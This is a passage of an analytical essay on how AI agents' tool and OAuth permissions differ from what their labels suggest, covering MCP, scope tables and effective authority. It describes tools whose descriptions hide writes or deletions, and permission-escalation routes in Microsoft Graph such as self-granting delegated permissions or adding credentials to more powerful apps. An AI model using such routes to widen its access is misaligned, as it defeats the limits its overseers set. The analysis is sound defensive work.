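# How Far Agent Permissions Differ from What They Allow, and Whether Agents Should Notice

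## Permissions, tools and agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through other software. It answers customers, moves money or edits databases by calling tools, which are functions that another program offers to the model, using credentials that a person or company has given it. A tool has a name, such as "query user profile", and a credential carries named permissions, such as "read". People read these names to decide what access to grant, and a model chooses its next call in much the same way, but the names don't determine what a call does when it runs.

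*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example of a tool, query_user_profile, that takes a user ID as its only argument. Its description reads "Query a user's profile information from the database by user ID." The code fetches the name and email address for that ID, then runs a second statement that sets the user's last_access field to the current time. The description doesn't mention this write. In a harsher version, the name and description stay the same, but the code deletes the user's record and returns the status "ok". The paper also reports a real case, a published tool server called zerops-mcp. Its documentation presents a read-only GitHub integration, but its code contains a function, updateUser, that modifies user information.

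The timestamp version is more instructive because it is not obvious that anything has gone wrong. Many systems record when someone last looked at a row. A person who approved a profile lookup probably wouldn't mind the change, but it would matter to someone who had assured an auditor that the agent changes nothing in the customer table.

This raises the questions of how large such gaps are across the permissions and tools that agents really use, and whether an agent should notice them. The older web's HTTP standard, which governs how browsers and servers communicate, partly answers the second question. It marks some requests as safe, meaning that the client "does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. Rose (2017), writing on a standards mailing list, pointed to the part of that text under which, if the server does something extra anyway, the client did not ask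 for it and "cannot be held accountable for it". Rose took the reason to be that the client cannot know what the server is doing. That is certainly true of a browser, but an agent can read documentation, compare results with expectations and ask its user a question, so the excuse may not fully apply to it.

### The path of one call

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced at the end of 2024. In MCP, a *server* is a program that offers tools, and a *host* is the application that runs the model and interacts with the user, such as Claude Desktop. The host contains one *client* for each server, which carries messages between the two. The server often connects to another service that holds the data, such as a database, a bank or a mail provider.

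Suppose a support worker asks an agent for the email address of user 4417. The tool query_user_profile runs on a remote server, and the database is a separate service behind it. Before the worker asks, the client has already requested the server's tool list and received each tool's name, description and input format. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, allows the server to check permissions at this stage and return only the tools that the caller's permissions cover. The host then passes the descriptions to the model. Li and colleagues stress that the model receives this text verbatim and has no other basis for working out what a tool does.

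The model picks query_user_profile and writes the argument 4417. This produces a request but doesn't execute it. The host can forward, hold or refuse the request, and the specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. A human reviewing the request sees the tool's name and a number, which is no more information than the model had.

Next the client sends the call to the server with an access token attached. The server has to verify that the token is valid and was issued for that server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies a 401 error for a missing or invalid token and a 403 error for a token with insufficient permissions, along with the names of the permissions the call needs, such as "files:write". This is the main permission check on the path, and it depends on the server's developer correctly judging what the call needs. If the developer thinks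 of query_user_profile as a lookup, the server will ask for a read permission, and the update will go through. The model gets no information from a successful check, and the error from a failed one goes to the client and may not reach the model.

The server uses a different credential to access the database. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* forbids the server to pass on the token it received from the client. If the service behind the server requires a token, the server must use a separate one issued by that service's own authorization server. The database therefore checks the server's credential, not the user's grant to the agent. If the server's credential allows updates, the timestamp changes regardless of what the user thought they had permitted.

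The server then returns a name and an email address to the client, which passes them to the model. The result does not mention last_access. In the deleting version, the model would receive the status "ok", which is perhaps odd for a lookup and would be its only clue to the deletion.

This path assumes that every check exists, but authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates directly with the client takes its credentials from its environment. MCP's *Security Best Practices* tells client makers to warn users that such servers run with the same privileges as the client. A local tool that edits files may therefore meet no check except the operating system's, which will let it do more or less what the user could do.

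What the server and the model each have access to also matters for who should notice. According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture page, a server should, by design, be unable to read the whole conversation, which stays with the host. The program that performs the write therefore has no record of what the user asked for. The model has the request but can't see how the program performs the write unless someone gives it the source code.

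### Scopes, roles and methods

The token in that story usually comes from OAuth, the standard by which a person lets one program use their account at another service without handing over a password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft, describes it as letting an application "obtain limited access to a protected resource". An earlier draft (IETF, 2021) gives the example of someone who wants a printing service to print photos they keep on a photo-sharing site. They log in with a server that the photo site trusts and approve the request, and that server issues the printing service its own token.

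The token's *scopes* determine how much access it gives. A scope is a short name, such as "files:read", for something the holder may do. The holder acts by calling *API methods*, the individual operations that a service offers to other programs, such as listing albums, fetching a photo or deleting a photo. Each scope allows a set of methods. A *role*, such as "viewer" or "administrator", also allows a set of methods, but an administrator typically assigns it to an account and it stays there, whereas a scope belongs to one grant.

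The service decides which methods each scope name covers. Connect2id's *How to define and manage OAuth 2.0 scopes* explains that the OAuth standard treats scopes as "opaque strings", pieces of text with no built-in meaning, so each deployment can define its own. Some services use scopes for specific actions and others for roles. "files:read" could therefore cover a list of file names in one service and the full contents of every file in another, and both services would be following the standard.

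In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) raise a different complaint, that a scope covers a kind of call but not its arguments. If a user tells an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers. Once the user agrees, the token works equally well for another amount or another recipient. Most such tokens are also *bearer* tokens, which anyone who holds them can use, and the service cannot tell one permitted use from the next. Sharma and colleagues reject finer scopes, such as "transfer up to 500", arguing that the combinations of amount, recipient and so on multiply too fast, and that some values, such as "a quarter of my Citi balance", do not exist until the task is under way and so cannot be written into a scope in advance.

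They conclude that OAuth makes agents over-privileged by design. That seems right for payments, where nearly all the harm comes from the arguments passed in the call. It is less relevant to query_user_profile, where the argument was fine and the problem was an extra operation that a well-designed scope could have excluded.

An agent's permissions can also diverge from what a person meant to allow over time. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, notes that OAuth captures a person's consent once, when they grant access, but the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the person never pictured. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the permissions can also grow. When a server rejects a call for lack of a scope, the client requests the scopes it now needs along with all those it requested before. At the first login, if the server does not specify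 which scopes it requires, the client requests every scope the server lists as supported. Under MCP's authorization rules, clients should request only what they need, and the list of supported scopes is meant to be a bare minimum, but the people who write servers decide what is on it.

### Tool descriptions and the four hints

Scopes determine what a credential can access. In MCP, a model has to rely on a tool's definition for what the tool will do. The definition consists of a name, a free-text description, an input format and a few optional extras, with no field for the scopes the tool uses or the operations its code performs. Even the name may not identify a single tool, because it only has to be unique within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool called "search".

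MCP's March 2025 revision added optional *annotations*, which consist of a display title and four yes-or-no hints for the client program. The definitions below follow Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers. The last column applies a strict reading of them to the version of query_user_profile that updates the timestamp.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if absent | Accurate value for the example |
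|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may do more than add data | True | True: it overwrites the old time |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | False: each call writes a new time |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as web search does | True | False: it touches one database |

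According to the reference page, read-only tools "don't create, update, or delete data in any system", so even a harmless timestamp disqualifies this lookup. An honest author would have to mark it as potentially destructive. The version that deletes the record would get the same marks, except that its idempotentHint would be true, because deleting the same record twice changes nothing the second time. Based on the hints alone, the deletion looks slightly safer than the lookup.

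People working on MCP know that its vocabulary for describing tools is limited. MCP Blog (2026) discusses a possible reversibleHint, which would distinguish moving a file to the trash from permanently deleting it, and a possible egressHint for tools that can send data out of the system.

Clients can use the hints to decide how to handle a tool. According to a post on the official Model Context Protocol blog, a client might skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool, show a warning before a destructive one, retry an idempotent call after a failure, and check the output of an open-world tool more carefully. The defaults are deliberately cautious, so a client that follows them assumes that a tool with no annotations is not read-only, may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

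### What use is a hint that nobody can trust?

A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification therefore requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. According to the MCP blog, when the original proposal was under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very valuable if it were reliable, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it had no reason to believe. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether, including the display title. Under the final compromise, every annotation is only a hint. Clients distrust hints by default, but a client that has reason to trust a particular server can choose to rely on its hints more.

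The defaults make Hosmer's position stronger than it may look. They already assume the worst on all four counts, so a hint that departs from them can only make the client less cautious, such as by skipping the prompt, retrying freely or treating the output with less suspicion. Those are the cases in which a false hint does damage. A cautious hint from an untrusted source is safe to believe, but it adds nothing for a client that already assumes the worst. It helps only clients that do not honour the defaults, and according to the blog post, clients vary in how strictly they do.

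The compromise also doesn't define what makes a server trusted. In practice, according to the same post, most clients treat any installed server as trusted and draw no further distinctions. This makes the rule much weaker, since an agent seldom calls tools from a server that nobody installed. Trusting a server's author also means trusting only their honesty, and the person who added the last_access line may not have meant to deceive anyone.

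Free-text descriptions are harder to handle safely than hints. The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification also treats "descriptions of tool behavior" in general as untrusted, but acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. A client that distrusts a hint can fall back on the default, but descriptions have no default, and a model that ignored them would have little else to use in choosing a tool.

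### Where the label and the effect come apart

A scope's name can differ from what it allows, as set out in the vendor's list of the methods each scope or role opens. The person who grants access usually sees the name but not the list. If a "read" scope also opens a method that exports an entire mailbox, the service is working as its makers intended, and they may well have documented it. The gap is between the ordinary meaning of "read" and the methods on the list, and anyone patient enough to read the list can find it.

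Whoever writes the MCP server writes the tool's description, and may leave out much of what the tool does through haste, vagueness or intent, as with the read-only integration that could modify users. The vendor's list doesn't help, because it covers the service's methods but not the tools that third parties build on them.

A tool's description can be complete when it is written and become wrong when the code changes. For example, a year later, a colleague might add a line to a tool that only reads profiles so that it records when each one was last opened. The tool now writes data, but its name, description and input format are the same. MCP lets a server notify clients when its list of tools changes, but this edit leaves the list unchanged.

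## Defining granted, effective and needed authority

Suppose someone asks an agent to put a dentist's appointment in their calendar for Tuesday at three, and gives it a permission labeled "calendar.write". They think this lets the agent add and change events. In this imaginary calendar service, the permission actually lets the agent do nine things: create, change, delete, list and open events; create and delete whole calendars; share a calendar with another person; and answer invitations. The agent only needs to create an event to add the appointment.

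The *granted authority* is what the person granting access could reasonably take the label to allow, which here is the two operations the user had in mind. The *needed authority* is the one operation the task requires. The *effective authority* is everything the agent can cause, directly or through further steps. Here it includes all nine operations and, less obviously, sending email.

Researchers who study permissions measure three different gaps, which are easy to confuse because all three start from the operations the agent holds permission for.

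| Gap | What it compares | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Label gap | What the permission allows, against what the label suggests | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Over-privilege | What the agent holds, against what the task needs | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| Change over time | What the permission allows now, against what it allowed at the time of the grant | 1 removed + 1 added = 2 |

The last row assumes that, a year after the grant, the service stops letting holders of the permission create calendars and starts letting them publish a calendar at a public web address. The permission still covers nine operations, the label gap is still seven, and the over-privilege is still eight, so the totals don't show that the agent can now make the user's appointments public.

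None of these figures can be calculated from another. If the service had listed all nine operations when it asked for consent, and the user had read the list, the label gap would be zero but the over-privilege would still be eight. If the user had asked the agent to reorganise all their calendars, and that job used every operation, the over-privilege would be zero but the label gap would still be seven. Neither figure depends on whether the service has changed since the grant. The only arithmetic link is that neither the label gap nor the over-privilege can exceed nine, the number of operations held.

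*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged. This figure doesn't show whether the people who wrote the workflows misread the permission labels. They may have understood the labels and chosen broad permissions for convenience.

### The footprint

The operations that a set of permissions directly authorises are its *footprint*. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, defines it formally. For a permission s, M(s) is the set of operations that the vendor says s authorises. For a set of permissions F, the footprint A(F) is the union of those sets:

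$$A(F) = \bigcup_{s \in F} M(s)$$

A union includes each operation only once. Suppose the agent also held "calendar.read", which allows listing and opening events. M(calendar.write) already contains both operations, so the agent would have two permissions but still only nine operations, and removing calendar.read would not change what it can do.

A set of permissions is sufficient for a task if its footprint contains every operation the task needs. One grant is smaller than another only if its footprint lies wholly inside the other's, so having fewer operations isn't enough. Suppose the same company offers a permission called "office.schedule", which allows creating events, booking rooms and reading the staff directory. It is sufficient for the dentist's appointment and covers three operations, while calendar.write covers nine. It still isn't the smaller grant, because it allows reading the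 staff directory and calendar.write doesn't. Neither footprint contains the other, so a user who wants to give the agent as little as possible has to decide whether they are more worried about the calendar or the directory. Xu found no single smallest grant for about 30% of the tasks generated from Microsoft's published tables and about 3% of those generated from Google's.

A footprint can overstate or understate what an agent can do. Xu notes that tables of methods leave out restrictions on particular resources, so an agent that can open only one calendar has the same footprint as one that can open every calendar in the company. In the case of the emails, the footprint understates what the agent can do.

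### Permission and authority

When someone creates an event in the imaginary service, the service emails an invitation to each guest. None of the nine operations is "send an email", and the agent has no mail permission, but it can still message any address by creating an event, listing the address as a guest and writing the message in the event's notes. If emailing counts as a separate item, the agent can make ten things happen, eight more than the user had in mind and nine more than the task needs.

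If the user limited the permission to creating events, the over-privilege measured in operations would be zero. The agent could still email anyone, because creating an event, the only operation the appointment requires, also lets it send email.

Real calendars work this way too. Programs reach Microsoft 365 through an interface called Graph. According to Microsoft's documentation, a program needs only the Calendars.ReadWrite permission to create an event, and the server then sends invitations to all the attendees. If one of the attendees is a meeting room with its own mailbox, the server accepts or rejects the request on the room's behalf, and if it accepts, it creates a second event in the room's calendar. In a thread on a Microsoft forum, *Ability to update or create an event without sending a notification email*, several developers asked for a way to switch off the emails, and one pointed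 out that Google offers this.

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) draws the distinction needed to describe such cases, adapting it from earlier work by Bishop and Snyder. A program's *permissions* determine what it may do to the things it can access directly. Its *authority* covers the effects it can cause, whether by permission or "indirectly by permitted interactions with other programs". In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file but not permission. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), uses a version in which Alice writes into the file whatever Bob asks her to.

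In the calendar example, the agent corresponds to Bob and the calendar service to Alice. The service can send mail, and does so whenever someone creates an event with guests. The agent's authority depends on what the service does as well as on the permissions, so nobody could determine it from a table of permissions alone.

Miller compares several ways of estimating what Bob can do. Checking his current permissions is easy but unsafe, since it can miss indirect routes. An analyst wants to know the authority Bob will eventually have, but calculating this is intractable because it depends on the behaviour of every program involved. An analyst can easily calculate a safe upper bound from the permissions by assuming that any program might pass on whatever it can access, but would then reject many harmless arrangements. Miller prefers a tighter bound that uses what is known about how some of the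 programs behave.

A footprint lists current permissions, so it belongs with the trivial and unsafe methods. It is still useful as long as nobody mistakes it for effective authority. The easy upper bound is probably not much use for agents because, on the most pessimistic assumption, an agent that can email people could cause anything those people can do.

Indirect access can arise without carelessness or malice. Miller describes a case in which Alice wants to let Bob use a resource, Carol, and be able to withdraw that access later. She gives Bob a program that forwards his requests to Carol and that she can switch off. This is good practice, but Bob won't appear on a security officer's list of everyone with permission to access Carol.

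MCP servers put agents in much the same position. The server uses its own credential for the database, so an audit of database access will list the server but not the agents that reach the database through it. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that an agent that logs in to a server can gain access to every tool there, and that someone can cause a tool to use the server's privileges for actions the request didn't call for.

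*Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms for a small programming language. For agents, Parkinson and colleagues define effective authority much as Miller does, as the operations on resources that the agent can cause the deployment to perform, directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. They concede that a credential issuer can measure only the authority it issued, and that credentials stored inside tools add to it. They regard how to account soundly for authority as an open research question.

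*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses "effective authority" in a nearly opposite sense, to mean what the agent may do under the current rules, within a ceiling that a responsible person has set. An agent that is technically able to place an order with a broker, but whose rules forbid it, lacks effective authority to place orders in this sense but has it in Miller's sense, unless something actually stops the order.

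### Needed by whom, and for what route

Needed authority depends on the tools available as well as the task. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that can each copy a file, cp and cat. cp receives the names of two files and opens them itself. Since the user might name any file, cp has to be able to open every file that the user can. cat receives two files that the user's shell has already opened, so it needs access only to those two.

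An over-privilege study that took the design of cp as given would correctly find that cp held exactly the authority it needed, but it would miss the main problem, which is the design itself. Similarly, the calendar appointment would need less authority if the service could create an event without inviting anyone, even though the user's request would be the same.

The authority an agent needs also changes during a task. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent may discover new subgoals as it works. Researchers can calculate over-privilege for a finished task from the calls the agent made, but the person who granted access had to estimate the need beforehand. That person may have had good reason to allow for steps that turned out to be unnecessary.

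### What to count

So far the gaps have been in operations, since vendors publish lists of them. Other units give different answers, even for calendar.write.

| Unit | Value for calendar.write | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 9 | How much each one can do, and to how many calendars |
| State-changing operations | 7 | What the agent can read and pass on |
| Services reached | 1, or 2 with email | How much the agent can do inside each service |
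| Worst possible harm | Deleting a calendar | Everything except the worst |

The number of operations depends partly on how the vendor divides its interface. If the service split "change an event" into separate operations for its time, place and guests, the total would rise from nine to eleven without giving the agent any more power. Counts of tools have the same weakness. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that reduce the number of tools an agent can see but leave each remaining tool as powerful as before.

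These counts also leave out how many things each operation can affect. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding agent with a GitHub token that lets it use about 40 tools in every repository its user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two of those tools, so about 38 are excess. If the user has 50 repositories and every tool works on all of them, the agent holds about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository and needs two. Limiting the token to one repository would remove nearly all of the excess combinations but none of the excess tools.

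Parkinson and colleagues suggest giving operations a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which includes changing who may do what. If these weights apply to each of the nine calendar operations separately, the total is 29, from two reads, six writes and one administrative operation (sharing a calendar). The appointment needs one write, which scores 3. Weighting operations is better than treating them all alike, but deleting an entire calendar still scores the same as answering an invitation. The weights also exclude confidentiality, which the proposal handles separately, so reading a medical record scores the same as reading a list of public holidays.

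Counting only state-changing operations makes sense if the concern is damage but works poorly if the concern is leaks, because a permission to read all of someone's mail would score zero.

A scale of worst possible harm may come closest to what people care about, but someone has to judge the harms, and a person worried about privacy might consider sharing a calendar worse than deleting it. Such scales also tend to rate a grant by the most dangerous action it allows and ignore the rest. Microsoft assigns each of its permissions a level from 1 to 4. Xu found two level 4 permissions that were each sufficient for the same task, although one reached 355 endpoints (the addresses at which a service accepts calls) and the other reached 11.

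Which of two permissions is broader can depend on what is counted. Xu considers the task of reading a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Either of two permissions is enough for this task, and neither contains the other. The bigquery permission authorises 286 methods across 10 services, while cloud-platform.read-only authorises 565 methods across 27, so bigquery is narrower by both counts. But it is broader if only methods that change state are counted, since it authorises 144 of them and cloud-platform.read-only authorises 61.

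Xu compared grants by their number of operations, number of state-changing operations, number of services reached and whether they included any administrative functions. Among pairs in which neither grant's footprint contained the other's, at least two of these measures disagreed about which grant was smaller in 28.7% of cases at Google, and in 15.7% and 23.4% of cases in Microsoft's two main modes of access. Such disagreement can arise only in these pairs, because a footprint contained in another can't have more operations, reach more services or include administrative functions that the other lacks. Xu recommends reporting all four measures side by side, which seems right, since a single score would hide how disagreements between them were resolved.

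### Whose reading of the label counts

The label gap of seven depends on the user's belief that calendar.write covered creating and changing events. Someone who also expected it to cover deleting, listing and opening events would count five operations as granted, leaving a gap of four. If the standard is the vendor's documentation, and that lists all nine operations, the gap is zero.

OAuth lets each service define its own scopes, so the vendor has a good claim to decide what a label means. But if the service's behaviour defines the label, the label can never be wrong and there is no gap to measure. Using the documentation as the standard makes a gap possible. If the documentation listed eight operations and the service allowed nine, the gap would be one. That gap is a useful measure of the documentation's accuracy, but it doesn't measure whether people know what they are granting.

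The user's understanding is closest to what consent is supposed to mean, but it is hard to establish. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use agents and a survey of another 115. Participants understood agents mainly through what they could see and review, such as outputs and logs, and were less sure what happened behind the scenes. Their decisions about permissions depended on the risk of the action, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. The same person might therefore take the same label to allow more on a test machine than on a live one.

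Approval records don't reliably show what users meant to allow. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Treating every one of those approvals as deliberate would lead a researcher to conclude that users meant to allow almost everything the agent asked to do.

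*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems for letting users control what agents may do. Five of them predict the rules from the user's request or other context, without asking the user to specify any. The authority the user has "granted" is then a program's guess, which may be wrong in different ways for different people. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This wouldn't suit someone who books through a specialist travel service, or someone who never wants to share their passport.

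If the standard is what a person *could reasonably* understand, the vendor isn't responsible for every private misreading, but it also can't define the gap away in a document that few users will open. The consent screen should count, since one that plainly lists all nine operations changes what a person can reasonably believe. The drawback is that careful researchers will sometimes disagree about what is reasonable. A study that reports a label gap of seven should therefore list the two operations it counted as covered by the label, so that a reader who would have expected five can recalculate the gap as four.

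## Reading a permission's reach from the vendor's tables

The easiest way to find out what a permission allows is to look it up. Google and Microsoft both publish files that list each operation with the permissions that allow it. Anyone can download these files and use a short script to find and compare the operations each permission allows, without an account or a test system, but the results cover only what the vendor has documented.

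In an older copy of Google's file for BigQuery, the row for datasets.get, which fetches a dataset's details, lists three scopes: bigquery, cloud-platform and cloud-platform.read-only. The row for datasets.delete lists only the first two. Any one of the listed scopes is enough to call a method, so a task that only fetches details has three candidate grants. If the task also includes deletion, cloud-platform.read-only is no longer a candidate, because it can't authorise the deletion and either of the other two scopes can authorise both steps alone. The analyst then computes each candidate's footprint and discards any candidate whose footprint contains another's. If only one grant remains, it is the smallest sufficient grant. If several remain, they are competing grants, and the analyst can't use the table to choose between them.

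Xu applied this procedure to everything the two companies publish. The Google files cover 517 APIs and 23,852 methods. Nearly half the methods list more than one scope, and one lists 73. Microsoft's single file covers 919 permissions for Graph and yields 22,305 endpoint bindings. Of these, 10,987 apply when an app acts for someone signed in with a work account, 2,512 when it acts for someone signed in with a personal account, and 8,806 when it acts on its own. Xu analysed the three modes separately because a permission granted in one is not valid in another.

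The files list operations but not tasks, so Xu constructed the tasks. In one set of Google tasks, each task consisted of all the methods of a single resource with 2 to 25 methods, such as everything a caller can do to a dataset. In another set, each task combined two, three or five methods drawn at random from the same API. For Graph, Xu grouped endpoints whose addresses begin with the same two parts and kept groups of 2 to 12. An exact search then found the minimal sufficient grants for each task. Where several had the same footprint, Xu kept the one with the fewest permissions and broke any remaining ties alphabetically.

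### How often there is no smallest grant

| Tasks | Number | Share with no unique smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, app acting for a work user | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, app acting on its own | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, personal accounts | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, all methods of one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, two random methods | 8,340 | 4.0% |
| Google, three random methods | 8,340 | 3.7% |
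| Google, five random methods | 8,340 | 3.4% |

The figure for personal accounts comes from only eight of the 24 tasks. Xu attributes the gap between the vendors to Google's finer scopes. Xu also built the Graph tasks differently, which could account for some of the gap. But on Google, two quite different ways of building tasks gave nearly the same rate, so the vendors' tables are probably the main reason.

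Many of the tasks share the same conflicts. The 147 Graph tasks behind the first row of the table involve only 51 distinct sets of competing grants, and the 90 Google resource tasks involve 24. A vendor could remove any of these conflicts by adding a permission that covers only the operations the competing grants share. That permission would be smaller than any of them and still enough for the task.

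In the median set of competing grants, the widest grant reaches 2.0 times as many operations as the narrowest on Google, and 3.6 times as many on Graph for work users. The gap is much larger in some sets. An agent that edits messages in a Microsoft Teams channel could hold a grant that reaches 6 operations or one that reaches 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, the figures are 248 and 12,247. In both cases the wider grant is still minimal under Xu's definition, so a benchmark that checks only whether an agent picked a minimal grant would score both choices as perfect.

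Microsoft's privilege level cannot settle most of these hard cases, because it gives the competing grants the same value in 67.4% of pairs when an app acts for a work user and in 74.4% when an app acts on its own. Xu also checked easier pairs, in which one grant wholly contains the other and there is a right answer, and the level tied about 61% of them. When Xu counted each distinct pair only once, the hard pairs were tied 0.6 points less often than the easy ones when the app acted for a work user, and 3.2 points more often when it acted on its own. The level is therefore coarse for easy and hard pairs alike. The ties among the easy pairs are arguably the worse problem, because an administrator who compared two grants by level would often miss that one included everything in the other and more.

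Google doesn't publish such a level, so Xu built a scale from HTTP verbs and method names, modelled on the one in a benchmark called FORTIS. It gave both permissions the same level in between 90.7% and 98.7% of Google's competing pairs. The simplest version also tied about nine in ten pairs on Graph, so the high rate of ties on Google comes mostly from the improvised scale.

The earlier disagreement rates for Xu's four risk measures, which were higher for Google than for Microsoft, count a pair once for every task in which it appears. Counting each pair only once gives 22.6% for Google and 30.7% and 23.7% for Microsoft Graph's two main modes, which reverses the order of the vendors. We can fairly conclude that the measures conflict in a substantial minority of cases, but not that either vendor is worse.

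### Does a read-only scope allow 61 kinds of change?

One of these conflicts is between the two scopes compared earlier for reading a BigQuery project's metadata. In the older file, Google describes the bigquery scope as "View and manage your data in Google BigQuery". Google describes cloud-platform.read-only as "View your data across Google Cloud services". Xu's counts for the two scopes follow.

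| | bigquery | cloud-platform.read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 286 | 565 |
| Services | 10 | 27 |
| Methods counted as state-changing | 144 | 61 |
| Remaining methods | 142 | 504 |
| State-changing share | 50% | 11% |

Someone mainly worried about an agent damaging data would choose the read-only scope, while someone worried about how much it can see would probably choose bigquery. Xu counts each API as a service, so some of the ten services behind the bigquery scope may be parts of what a customer would call BigQuery.

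Xu counts 61 methods that appear to change something under a scope labeled "View your data". If they do, the label is badly wrong, but Xu did not run the methods. The count is based on the HTTP verb, the word in a web request that marks its general type. GET fetches something, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE usually create, replace, alter or remove it. Google also uses POST for reads that have to send a lot of detail, so Xu excluded methods with names typical of reads. Xu doesn't list the 61 that remained, and some may be reads with unusual names.

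The method jobs.query, which runs a database query, shows why the count is hard to interpret. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for jobs.query, gives its verb as POST and lists cloud-platform.read-only among the scopes it accepts. Xu doesn't specify whether the name filter excluded it, and neither classification would be quite right. Most queries only fetch rows, but the query text can also be an INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE statement, and the response has a field for the number of rows it affected. Other statements may require permission to manage IAM policies, the rules about who can access what. Google Cloud's *BigQuery IAM roles and permissions* includes an account permission for changing those rules on a dataset. A scope doesn't restrict the query text, which is an argument, so a single row in the table covers everything from counting records to changing who can see them.

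The table can't show whether BigQuery would run a DELETE statement for a caller holding only the read-only scope, but there is some evidence that it wouldn't. Google Cloud tells customers of Looker, its data analysis product, that users with read-only BigQuery scopes can't execute write operations in Looker's query tool, although it doesn't specify whether Looker or BigQuery blocks them. In *Access Denied*, a post on a Google Cloud forum, a user had given an account every available permission and still got a BigQuery error that a "write scope" was required. BigQuery evidently checks some calls for a write scope, but the post concerns an upload, and a query may be handled differently.

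This uncertainty hardly affects the comparison between the two scopes. Both allow jobs.query, so reclassifying it would change both counts equally. Even if all 61 methods change something, bigquery would have the lower count only if at least 84 of its 144 methods changed nothing. The label gap of the read-only scope is much less certain. Anywhere from none to all of the 61 could be real changes, so the number is not evidence of a mislabelled scope until someone has checked the methods. The files are public, so an analyst could extract the 61, read their descriptions and test the doubtful ones.

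### Permissions that can grant permissions

Suppose a company wants an agent to review which apps have access to its Microsoft 365 data and to set up access for new ones. The agent would need to list and create permission grants. If it acts on its own, it could use either of the two level 4 permissions mentioned earlier: Directory.ReadWrite.All, with 355 endpoints, or DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All, with 11. Judging by the number of endpoints, the second is the more cautious choice, and the equal rating looks like a mistake.

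DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All covers 11 endpoints, but Microsoft cautions that it lets an app "elevate privileges for any app, user, or group in your organization". To do this, the app only has to create a record, because Graph stores each permission grant as one. The record identifies the app receiving access, the service it can use and the permissions it has. It also specifies whether the app may act for one user or, with the value AllPrincipals, for every user in the organisation. The service can be any API that has delegated permissions, including Graph itself. Microsoft warns that nobody reviews or confirms grants created this way and that they take effect immediately.

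In Microsoft's worked example, the record gives an app the permission Group.Read.All for all users. The permission's display name is "Read all groups", but its full description also covers the groups' calendars, conversations and files. An administrator who saw only the display name might approve access to far more than a list of groups and their members.

An agent with access to 11 endpoints can thus grant itself or another app much wider access. An important limit is that the new permissions are *delegated*, so the app can use them only on behalf of a signed-in user. Microsoft explains that access stays within that user's own permissions. The agent would have to wait for people to sign in to the app that received the grant. If one of them is a senior administrator, the limit may not restrict the agent much.

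Microsoft's permissions reference describes two other ways for an app to gain access beyond its footprint.

| Permission | What it covers directly | How the holder can gain more |
|---|---|---|
| DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All | Grants of delegated permissions | Create a grant for an app, then use it when someone signs in |
| AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All | Grants of permissions that work without a user | Grant itself more permissions, with no need for a sign-in |
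| Application.ReadWrite.All | Apps and their credentials, but not grants | Add a credential to a more powerful app and act as that app |

Application.ReadWrite.All is the easiest permission to misjudge, because an app that has it may be able to use another entity's existing grants without creating new ones. Its description rules out managing consent grants, which might reassure a careful reader. But a separate note warns that permissions for managing credentials let an app act as other entities and use their privileges.

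Directory.ReadWrite.All is also enough to create permission grants, so its holder can give apps delegated permissions in the same way. Both permissions in the original pair can therefore lead to much the same delegated access, which makes Microsoft's decision to rate them equally easier to defend than it would seem from the endpoint counts. Directory.ReadWrite.All still allows more in one respect, because an app that holds it can change a good deal of directory data without waiting for anyone to sign in. The footprints do differ about thirtyfold, as Xu says, but that ratio greatly overstates the difference in what the holders could eventually do.

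An analyst can extend the footprint calculation to allow for this. For each operation o, let G(o) be the set of permissions that the caller can obtain by using it. For most operations this set is empty. Starting from the permissions the agent holds, F₀, the analyst repeatedly adds whatever the current footprint makes obtainable:

$$F_{n+1} = F_n \cup \bigcup_{o \in A(F_n)} G(o)$$

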